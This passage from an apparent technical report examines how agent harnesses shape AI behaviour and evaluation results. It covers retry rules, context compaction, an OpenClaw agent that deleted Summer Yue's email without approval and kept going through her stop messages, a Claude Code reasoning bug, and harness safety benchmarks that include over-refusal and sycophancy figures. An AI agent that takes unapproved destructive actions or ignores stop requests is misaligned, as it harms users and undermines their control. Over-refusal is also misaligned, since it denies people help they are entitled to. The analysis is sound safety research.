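Benchmarks need retries too, because the test environment sometimes fails. When the KAT-Coder developers checked a sample of their early training runs, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the environment. Counting every such run against the model would make its score depend partly on how reliable the environment is.

One solution is to publish a rule for repeating runs. In *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 581 questions about the files on three simulated personal computers. They repeated a run if the output was malformed or empty, if a tool failure blocked access to a file, or if the run hit a hard time limit, but never because the answer was wrong. This prevents the most obvious abuse, repeating a run until the agent gets the right answer.

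Even this rule can raise a score if malformed outputs are more common on hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and the evaluators repeat malformed runs until they get a readable answer:

| Tasks | Correct at first | Wrong at first | Malformed at first | Correct after repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 18% | 2% | 81.6% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 40% | 33.3% |
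| All | 50% | 29% | 21% | 57.5% |

The score rises by 7.5 points, almost entirely because the agent gets extra attempts at the hard tasks. A second agent that was correct equally often on the first attempt, but gave wrong answers where the first gave malformed output, would stay at 50%. The first agent would look better, even though a user who ran each task once would get the same number of correct answers from both.

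The repeats would be fair if a failing network had caused the malformed outputs at random, since they would show how the agent performs on a working network. They are unfair when an agent produces nothing usable because the task is too hard for it. Yang and colleagues found that scores fell as questions became harder, but this does not show that malformed outputs became more common. They also report that ChatGPT's agent mode often gave incomplete outputs that required another run, so the rule could have affected its score.

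*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses a stricter rule based on the cause of the failure. It repeats runs that fail because of a service outage or a broken sandbox, but not those in which the agent times out, exceeds its context limit or refuses the task, so a refusal counts as the model's answer.

Retry rules should also be the same for every system in a comparison. *MathlibPR* gives plain models up to two chances to repair malformed output but gives none to Codex and Claude Code, so part of any difference between the plain models and these two agents may come from the retries. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) repeats a run only after a fault in the test equipment or the model service, and it keeps the records of both the failed run and its replacement, so an auditor can work out how much the repeats changed the score.

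## A deleted inbox and a forgetful coding agent: what was dropped from the context

A harness also removes parts of the model's input as a job grows longer. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's email after its harness apparently dropped her instruction to wait for approval, and the agent in Claude Code misbehaved after a bug removed its record of its own reasoning.

### Three minutes in Summer Yue's inbox

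Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran the AI agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. It had handled what she called her toy inbox without trouble for weeks before she gave it her real one in February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts when she asked it to look at this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

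The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post of February 23 and describes her screenshot, which shows her messages and the agent's commands. One command included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for mail on a "keep list". At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

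Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to her, though many retellings treat it as established.

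### Did compaction erase the rule?

The explanation fits how OpenClaw works. According to its documentation from that month (OpenClaw, 2026), OpenClaw automatically compacts long conversations and may then retry the original request with the shortened text. According to *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, by the OpenClaw maintainer VelvetShark, the summary covers everything except roughly the last 20,000 tokens, which stay unchanged. OpenClaw also reloads certain files from disk, such as `MEMORY.md`, so a rule in one of those files survives compaction.

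Yue's explanation therefore requires that her rule existed only in the chat, that more than about 20,000 tokens followed it, and that the summary left it out. The rule probably did exist only in the chat, since the agent wrote a similar one into `MEMORY.md` only after the deletions. A large inbox could easily supply the 20,000 tokens. The omission could be confirmed only by reading the summary.

OpenClaw has a safeguard for this situation. Shortly before compaction, it prompts the model to save anything important to a file. VelvetShark gives the default settings as a reserve of 20,000 tokens and a further margin of 4,000, so with a context window of 200,000 tokens the prompt comes at

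$$200{,}000 - 20{,}000 - 4{,}000 = 176{,}000$$

If the conversation is just below that point and a tool returns more than 24,000 tokens, the text jumps past the limit. OpenClaw then compacts everything before the model can save anything. This could happen with a big batch of email but probably not with a toy inbox. VelvetShark also notes that developers fixed several compaction bugs in late February, so Yue's agent may have been running a faulty version.

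A long job may go through compaction several times, with each summary based partly on the last. If a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. (The 95% is invented, and a rule that the first summary states clearly may well be safer in later ones.)

The weeks of good behaviour on the toy inbox are the best evidence in the model's favour, because they suggest that it obeyed the rule when the rule was in its context. But the two inboxes may have differed in more than compaction. A model can follow an early instruction less reliably when a lot of text comes after it, even if the instruction is still in the context. The agent also had an archiving job on other accounts, where it apparently had permission to act, and it may have carried that permission over to an inbox where it had none.

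Windows Central quotes Yue's reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She said she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find, but thought she might have missed something, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet".

The agent's later apology is weak evidence of whether the rule against deleting without approval was still in its context when the deletions began. Gizmodo reports that the agent acknowledged remembering the rule and having "violated" it, which, taken literally, means compaction had not erased the rule. But Yue got this answer by asking the agent afterwards what had happened, and her question may have repeated the rule. The agent might also have found the rule in the original transcript, which OpenClaw keeps on disk after compaction. A model can write a convincing apology from either source, even if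 the rule was missing from its context earlier.

Yue may well have seen that compaction took place, because OpenClaw's status command counts compactions. But she would have had to read the summary to know that it had dropped her rule. No full log of the session is known to be public.

Even if the rule did vanish, the model may be partly at fault, because OpenClaw's compaction uses a model to write the summary. A model that has the whole conversation and leaves out "wait for my approval" has made its own mistake. The later deletions would not count as the model's own behaviour under the definition used earlier, because its input was incomplete by then.

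The harness's developers would share the blame for the omission, because they chose to rely on a summary to preserve the rule. They could have kept the user's messages word for word, which usually takes little space compared with the contents of an inbox. They also write the instructions for the summary. Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute, lets developers configure these choices. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, compaction starts by default when the context is 90% full, and a developer can add instructions about what to preserve.

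### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" did not stop OpenClaw

Separately, there is good evidence that the harness was at fault for the failure of Yue's stop messages. At the time, OpenClaw would end a run if the user sent the command `/stop` or one of six words alone: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The old code, visible in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, ignored capitalisation but otherwise required an exact match. None of Yue's messages matched, so OpenClaw treated them as ordinary chat.

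Yue's ordinary chat messages may not have reached the model in time. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation dated January 16, describes a default mode called "collect", which held new messages until the current run had finished and then gave them to the model together. If Yue kept the default, the model went on deleting her mail without receiving any of her objections. The screenshot fits this explanation, since it shows no answer even to her question about what the agent was doing. But her setting is unknown. OpenClaw also had a "steer" mode, which passed messages to the model during a run, and if she had switched to that, the continued deletions would be strong evidence that the model was at fault.

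OpenClaw's developers soon expanded the stop list from six entries to 20, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The tests for that revision specified that "do not do that" should not end a run, but version 2026.2.24-beta.1 added the phrase to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes do not mention Yue, but the release was almost certainly a response to the incident, since the new entries match all three of her stop messages and it came within days of her post.

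According to realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026), the queue's default later changed to steer, on April 29. That helps a user who writes something outside the list, such as "please stop deleting my email", which OpenClaw still handles as chat. But OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* says such a message takes effect "at the next model boundary", meaning the next time the model runs. If the model has already launched a command that loops through the whole inbox, the message could reach it after the last deletion.

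Openclaw Newsletter (2026) reports that until a fix in June, even the official stop command, `/stop`, did nothing while OpenClaw was running a compaction the user had requested.

### A rule that no software enforced

Whatever happened to the instruction, the agent could delete mail without approval because it had access to the account and only a written instruction required it to wait. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after weeks with the toy inbox. VelvetShark concludes more generally that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and recommends permission gates and limits on tools.

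A gate in the harness would have prevented the unapproved deletions under every explanation of the incident. It would hold each deletion until the user approved a list of the messages involved, even if the model had lost the rule, misread it or ignored it. One approval could cover the whole list, so Yue would not have had to approve each email separately. The agent's own remedy was to save a rule to show the plan, get explicit approval and then execute. This is weaker because a model can still fail to follow the rule, even though compaction can't remove it.

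The missing gate does not entirely excuse the model. Even if the summary reduced the job to "clean up the inbox", the model chose a command it labelled the "nuclear option" when a more cautious model might have asked which mail Yue wanted to keep. But nobody can tell how clear the remaining instructions were without seeing the summary. They may have included the criteria for a mass deletion, with no hint that Yue had yet to approve it.

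Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California raised the incident on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a large technology fair in Barcelona. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she used that term for companies that blame an algorithm when something goes wrong, and called for an audit of every step an agent takes. "Compaction did it" could become the same kind of excuse, even though compaction and the lack of a gate were both foreseeable parts of the product.

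### How Claude Code lost its reasons

The second case is much better documented because the company that wrote the harness traced the fault through its own code. After weeks of complaints that Claude Code had become worse, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) identified three causes, all in the software around the models. They also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

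| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept clearing earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The bug began as an attempt to save time and money. When a conversation continues, the server can reuse its earlier processing of the same text, which it keeps in a *prompt cache*. After a period of inactivity, the server discards the cache and has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context returns after an hour and can use up a significant part of a usage limit on the next message.

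Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so on later turns the model can read why it made each edit or tool call. Anthropic's engineers planned to remove the older reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The cache would have expired by then, so a shorter conversation would take less processing. After that, Claude Code was supposed to resume sending the full reasoning history.

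Instead, the setting stayed on, so the API kept only the most recent block of reasoning for every later request in that session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, that message started a new turn, and the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work.

Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy a software project. The agent opens a folder named `legacy_config`, works out that a nightly backup depends on it, and leaves it alone. A few turns later, the conversation still shows that the agent opened the folder but no longer includes the reason for keeping it. When the user asks the agent to delete anything unused, it may delete the folder unless it works out again that the backup depends on it.

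Anthropic reported no harm of that kind. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools, which is incorrect rather than unsafe behaviour. Many also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because each removal changed the conversation, so the cached version no longer matched and the server had to process the text again.

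The other two changes were deliberate. Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users disagreed with this trade-off, and most never changed the setting, even after Anthropic made it more visible.

Anthropic added the word limits because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. It instructed the model to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

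InfoQ quoted a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic withdrew the limits. The user cited phrases such as "short and concise", which are different from the lines Anthropic quoted, so both accounts may be right.

### Why the tests missed it

The clearing bug went undetected through human and automated code review, unit tests, tests of the whole program and daily use by Anthropic's staff, partly because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. A test that gives the agent a job and then closes the session would never trigger it. Anthropic called such stale sessions a corner case, but they are routine for some users. Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones.

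Two unrelated changes made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic was running an experiment with message queues on its internal servers, so staff were using a slightly different system from customers. A change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An unrelated piece of code had also hidden Anthropic's faulty token selector in 2025.

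The fault also depended on how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature worked together, so a reviewer who saw only one part of the code could miss it. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty change with all the relevant code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic plans to give the reviewer more of the surrounding code, have more staff use the public version, and run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

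### Why it looked like a worse model

To users, the three changes looked like one model getting worse inconsistently. By Anthropic's dates, only the first two were ever in effect together, from March 26 to April 7, although InfoQ described the three as overlapping in its headline. None was active between April 10 and April 16. A user who kept the default settings and often left sessions open could have seen Claude Code get worse twice, recover, and get worse again. Someone who had set the effort to high and always started new sessions might have noticed nothing until April 16.

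Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Stella Laurenzo published her own audit, which according to InfoQ covered 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, with less reasoning. This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour had changed, and it fits Anthropic's explanation. But new weights, a lower effort setting or a prompt that asks for brevity could each reduce reasoning before an edit, and it may not be possible to tell which was responsible from session files alone.

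Some work may have gone to a different model. Reddit users reported that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only the detailed logs showed it. Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss this. Users whose tasks went to Haiku could notice worse work and wrongly conclude that Opus had declined.

Willison concluded that the models were not to blame. This is clearest for the clearing bug, which removed text that the designers meant the model to have. With the effort setting and the word limits, the model received what Anthropic intended but did worse work. The people who chose them are still responsible, but the 3% drop also depended on how Opus 4.6 and 4.7 responded to the word limits. Another model might have obeyed the same limits without losing accuracy.

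### Losing a rule and losing a reason

An agent can sometimes recover a reason that was dropped from its context. In the `legacy_config` example, the backup script is still on the disk, so an agent can reread it and reach the same conclusion. Rereading takes time and tokens, and it would produce the kind of repetition that Claude Code's users noticed. Yue's rule, however, existed only in her message. Nothing in an inbox shows that its owner wants to approve deletions first, so an agent that has lost the rule has no reason to look for it.

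The evidence is stronger for the coding agent, though. Anthropic could name the change that introduced its bug, the setting that stayed on and the version that fixed it. Yue's account is a plausible inference from an agent that behaved well on a small inbox and badly on a large one. To test it, an investigator would need the exact text that OpenClaw sent to the model just before the first deletion. That text would show whether compaction had removed the instruction to wait or the model had disobeyed it.

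## Six models tested for safety with and without a harness

David Gringras tested how much harnesses change safety by giving six models the same questions with and without a harness. Single incidents can't show the general effect, because nobody reran the same job without the harness. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras traces the idea for the comparison to an exercise in which government AI institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test and got different scores, which they blamed on differences in output parsing and token limits.

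Gringras published the first results early in the year and revised them in October. Several changed substantially.

### Four ways to ask the same question

The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each received 2,617 questions under four conditions. In the direct condition, a program sent the question in a single call and recorded the answer. The other three conditions added a simple harness.

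The first harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Gringras gave the model only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. In the multi-agent harness, the model drafts an answer, a second copy of the model criticises the draft, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls (the workers) answer those, and a last call combines their answers.

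The questions came from existing safety benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 800 | Choosing the answer the text supports, or "unknown" if the text doesn't say |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer over a common misconception |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (over-refusal) | 500 | Answering 375 harmless requests and refusing 125 unsafe ones |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an opinion other than the one the user seems to want |

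Three of the four use multiple choice, so a program could extract the chosen letter and compare it with the right one. For the over-refusal requests, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each response was a refusal.

Gringras *preregistered* the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to present a chance pattern as the expected result. Of four predictions about particular benchmarks, only the prediction that the multi-agent harness would reduce sycophancy was correct. Gringras had expected no harness to affect TruthfulQA, but the largest loss was on that benchmark.

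The plan required 62,808 answers, and the final analysis has 60,112. Much of the difference comes from Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy results, which Gringras discarded because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those requests.

### One extra failure in 14

With direct calls, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time across the four benchmarks. ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), which is about one extra failure in every 14 cases on this mix of questions.

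Gringras used *equivalence testing* to decide whether the two smaller changes were negligible. In this method, a researcher sets a margin in advance within which a difference is too small to matter, then checks whether all the plausible values for the difference fall inside it. An ordinary significance test is used to look for evidence that a difference isn't zero. If there is none, the difference may be tiny, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

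The margin was 2 points in either direction. The 90% confidence intervals, which are usual for this test, ran from -1.19 to -0.30 for ReAct and from -1.37 to -0.28 for the multi-agent harness. Both fit inside the margin and neither includes zero, so the data suggest a real but small average loss of safety.

How much a 2-point fall matters depends on the starting rate. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4%, while a fall from 76% to 74% raises it only from 24% to 26%.

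The average also combines benchmarks that moved in different directions. This table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points, for cases with a result in both conditions:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | -0.2 | -7.6 | -8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | -19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | -5.2 | -0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

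Only four of the twelve changes passed the equivalence test. The multi-agent harness looks harmless overall largely because its gain on TruthfulQA offsets its loss on BBQ. The BBQ loss would still matter to a company that screens job applications and cares mainly about bias.

Even the 6.7-point gain for map-reduce is only partly an improvement. Three quarters of the over-refusal requests are harmless, so a model that complied with everything would score 75%. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 also refused fewer of the unsafe ones, 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

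### How map-reduce loses the answer options

In an invented example in the style of BBQ, Maria (24) and Helen (71) are at a bank's help desk. The question is who can't work the bank's app, and the options are (A) Maria, (B) Helen and (C) cannot be determined. Nothing in the text shows who it is, so the safe answer is C.

A model that receives the whole question can choose option C. Under map-reduce, the first call might split the question into "What problems do people have with banking apps?" and "Which age groups find these apps difficult?" The workers receive neither the original question nor its options. One of them correctly reports that older people have more trouble on average. The last call receives this report along with the full question, which gives it a reason to pick Helen even though no worker gave a prejudiced answer.

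Gringras checked the prompts that the workers received and found that between 0% and 4% of them, depending on the sample, contained the answer options. DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% with direct calls to 28.9% under map-reduce.

To test this explanation, Gringras passed the answer options on to every worker. In the results from early 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 89.0% on a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions when asked directly, 75.0% under map-reduce, and 87.5% under map-reduce with the options restored. It recovered 12.5 of the 14 points it had lost, or 89%. Mistral recovered 73% of its loss, DeepSeek 64% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 had lost little and did slightly worse with the options restored. Gringras later rescored these cases with a single program, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the missing options probably caused much of the loss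 in at least some models.

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a map-reduce harness that lets the workers see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, it lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 4 points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28. The sample is small, but it also suggests that the large loss comes from how Gringras's harness divides the work rather than from dividing the work at all.

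Gringras's February post went further and concluded that "The scaffold finding was actually a format finding." The October revision is rightly more cautious. The test with restored options covered only two of the four benchmarks, so it can't show how much of the overall 7.3-point loss came from missing options and how much from other effects of splitting a task.

### Multiple choice and open-ended answers

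Because of the missing options, Gringras tested the answer format separately. Five of the models answered 220 questions twice, once with options and once in their own words. The questions came from five sets, two of which were controls that measure knowledge instead of safety.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
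| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | -1.0 pp |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | -9.2 pp |

The models looked 5 to 20 points safer when they answered in their own words instead of choosing from options, so removing the options can't by itself explain the damage from map-reduce. The damage more likely arises when workers answer without the options and the last call has to turn their answers into a letter.

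Part of the format gap comes from scoring. A program scores multiple-choice answers by their letter, while a language model judges open-ended ones. Suppose a user with strong political views asks for an opinion, and the tested model writes that there are good arguments on both sides. The judge may count that as resisting pressure. In the multiple-choice version, the tested model has to pick a side, and the program marks it as sycophantic if it picks the user's.

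In the February post, Gringras argued from the two controls that the judge wasn't lenient, since a lenient judge should have raised those scores too. This argument is weak. The judge had different instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on some and strict on others. The control on facts about AI had only ten questions. MMLU questions are harder without answer options to recognise, which could lower scores and hide the effect of a lenient judge. The October revision acknowledges that these controls can't rule leniency out.

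The multiple-choice scores weren't stable either. In February, the open-ended score on BBQ was 16.2 points higher than the multiple-choice score. The open-ended score has stayed at 99.2% since then, but the multiple-choice score has risen from 83.0% to 94.3%, so the gap has shrunk by more than two thirds.

There is separate evidence that the format changes a model's behaviour as well as how a program scores it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they refused the open-ended version most of the time. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on these questions as on those they never refused in open-ended form.

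To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to picking an answer letter. Attention heads are small components that pass information between tokens. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, although a refusal remained unlikely. The effect was weaker in Qwen. The trigger was the instruction to answer with a letter, so requesting a format can suppress refusals even when no software enforces the format.

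Answer format can also change which model looks best. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small models on modified BBQ questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased when it chose from fixed answers and the least biased when it wrote its own. According to the paper, the scoring may have been too cautious on some open-ended answers, which would make them look less biased than they were.

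### Scoring errors that looked like findings

A simpler way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I can't help". An earlier version of Gringras's study used this method, contrary to the preregistered plan. A keyword search can misclassify a long refusal that explains its reasons as partial help. Across 11,622 responses, agreement between the keyword search and the judge was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

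Gringras then checked five exploratory findings with both methods, and the keyword search would have changed four of them. The keyword search classed 39.3% of the partial answers within a harness as leaking information that the model should have withheld, compared with 4.4% for the judge. On borderline requests, DeepSeek became 14.2 points more permissive according to the keyword search, but 3.6 points less permissive according to the judge. Only the finding that map-reduce reduces over-refusal was similar under both methods, at 15.3 points by keywords and 13.7 by the judge.

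The judge is better but imperfect. Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict as the judge on about 95% of the responses it rechecked. GPT-5.2 rechecked a smaller sample and agreed less, scoring 0.49 on the same scale.

A scoring program can also extract the wrong letter from an answer. Gringras tested two commercial frameworks and found a 48-point gap between them on facts about AI. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter, so it read "I" as the answer when a model began with "I can determine that". One framework tended to produce long answers and the other a bare letter, so the error affected only the first. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points.

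In the same tests, the program left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model chose "unknown", which looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras found both errors, which the statistical checks had missed, by reading the prompts and responses.

The results also depend on how unreadable answers are counted, as they did in the studies of constrained decoding. An unreadable answer doesn't show that the model chose anything unsafe. ReAct lowers Gemini's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 1.6 points if these answers count as unsafe, but raises it by 0.6 points if they are left out.

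### Opposite effects on different models

Across all the benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1. It raised Llama 4's by 0.9 and Gemini's by 0.8.

The contrast is sharpest on sycophancy. The average share of answers that resisted the user's view hardly moved under map-reduce, from 33.8% to 34.2%. But Opus fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. A developer who relied on the average would wrongly conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy in either model.

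One possible reason is that some models copy the user's opinions into the smaller questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of its splits. It resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time in those cases, compared with 46.0% in the rest. Llama mentioned them in only about a quarter of its splits. But Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways. The last call also includes the user's full description in every case.

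Llama's gain may not mean that it became more independent. On a question with two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, so a harness that made Llama's choices more random would also raise its score from 11%.

The wording of a harness's prompts can matter as much as its structure. Gringras built three harnesses that made the same four calls and differed only in their instructions. With neutral instructions, accuracy on 300 BBQ questions stayed within 4 points of the direct result for every model. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered that accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA for all six, by up to 18.7 points.

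Most of the loss on BBQ came from questions where the text gives the answer, on which the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. If the text says that Helen can't work the app, a model warned about bias may still refuse to name her. That answer is wrong, but it would be misleading to call the model more prejudiced. The critic in the multi-agent harness also had instructions to look for bias, which may explain some of that harness's 7.6-point loss.

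Some of the changes on individual questions would have happened without any harness. Each model answered each question only once per condition, and even at temperature 0 (which GPT-5.2 doesn't let users set), a second run can give a different answer.

### Why 0.5% of the variation can still matter

Gringras also calculated that the benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in results, the model 1.5% and the harness 0.5%. Harnesses still matter despite their small share.

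The benchmark's share is large mainly because the tests differ in difficulty. With direct calls, the models scored 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. A developer can make an agent safer by choosing a different harness, but not by choosing an easier test.

The explained share is also small for almost any realistic change in a yes-or-no result. Suppose half of all answers come from a system that is safe 76% of the time and half from one that is safe 69% of the time. The average is 72.5%, and each system is 3.5 points away from it. The share of the variation that the choice of system explains is

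$$\frac{0.035^2}{0.725 \times 0.275} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. The numerator is the variation between the two systems, and the denominator is the total variation among yes-or-no answers with that average. A loss of 7 points, enough to cause an extra failure in every 14 cases, therefore explains well under 1% of the variation. Most of the rest comes from the fact that some answers are safe and others unsafe within each system.

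The 0.5% is also small because it covers only the average effect of each harness, so Opus's loss and Llama's gain on sycophancy largely cancel out. Yet for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the gap between the best and worst harness was 47.5 points. The figure also depends on which harnesses Gringras chose, and two of the three changed results little on average. A study with three harnesses like map-reduce would probably have produced a different figure.

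A single overall safety score is hard to defend for similar reasons. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score would distinguish the models if someone repeated the study with other harnesses and benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. That range runs from useless to very good, largely because only five models had complete data. In February, Gringras had reported an estimate of zero and argued that no overall score could be reliable. The revised estimate supports the weaker conclusion that nobody should base a decision to release a model on this score.

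### Proxy tests and harmful behaviour

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Small choices about prompts or answer extraction could have unintentionally favoured Opus. Without Opus, the loss from map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main result doesn't depend on that model, but the small losses from the other two harnesses are no longer statistically significant. A configuration error also limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed the harnesses 2,048. This may have cut short some of the harnesses' longer answers.

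More importantly, the benchmarks are only proxies for harmful behaviour. None of the questions gave a model files to delete or email to send. An agent could score well on all four benchmarks and still wipe an inbox, and a low truthfulness score doesn't show that an agent would. The harnesses also had no long-term memory, compaction or outside tools, which made them much simpler than a product like Claude Code.

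Harnesses can have far larger effects on how models respond to requests for dangerous help. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both directly and through five harnesses built for scientific work. They made each request three times and counted it as a failure if any response was harmful. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests. It failed on 20% in a harness called ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent, but only 2% in STELLA. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, did no worse in any of the five harnesses than it did without one.

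That study doesn't identify which part of each harness caused the change. A harness that makes a model better at chemistry could also turn a vague answer into a harmful one, even if the model is no more willing to help. But an increase of 70 points shows that Gringras's average of less than one point for two simple harnesses is a poor guide to the effect of specialised ones.

*ClawsBench* (2026) comes closer to incidents like Yue's, because it counts unsafe actions by agents in simulated workspaces. In OpenClaw with full instructions, GPT-5.4 took an unsafe action in 7% of the safety tests and Claude Opus in 23%. The rate also depended on the harness, rising with written guides to the tools and coming back down when a general set of instructions was added. In Gemini CLI, the study traced a difference in unsafe actions to its "fail-open" design, which lets an action go ahead when a safety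 check fails to work.

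## Testing the same models in different harnesses

Most agent benchmarks run each model in a single harness. If Claude in Claude Code beats GPT in Codex, the cause could be a better model, a better harness or an unusually good match between the two. A *crossed design* separates these causes by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. Gringras's safety comparison used this design, and several larger studies from 2026 apply it to agents that do real computer work.

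### Averages and interaction residuals

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks each of two models solved in each of two harnesses, Pi and OpenHands (an open platform that works with many companies' models).

| | OpenHands | Pi | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
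| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Harness's average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

If a good harness helped every model equally, the averages would predict each result. Claude averages 27.5 tasks, and OpenHands is 2.5 tasks better than the overall average, so Claude in OpenHands should solve 30. It solved 36. The difference of 6 is the *interaction residual*, the part of a result that belongs to the pairing:

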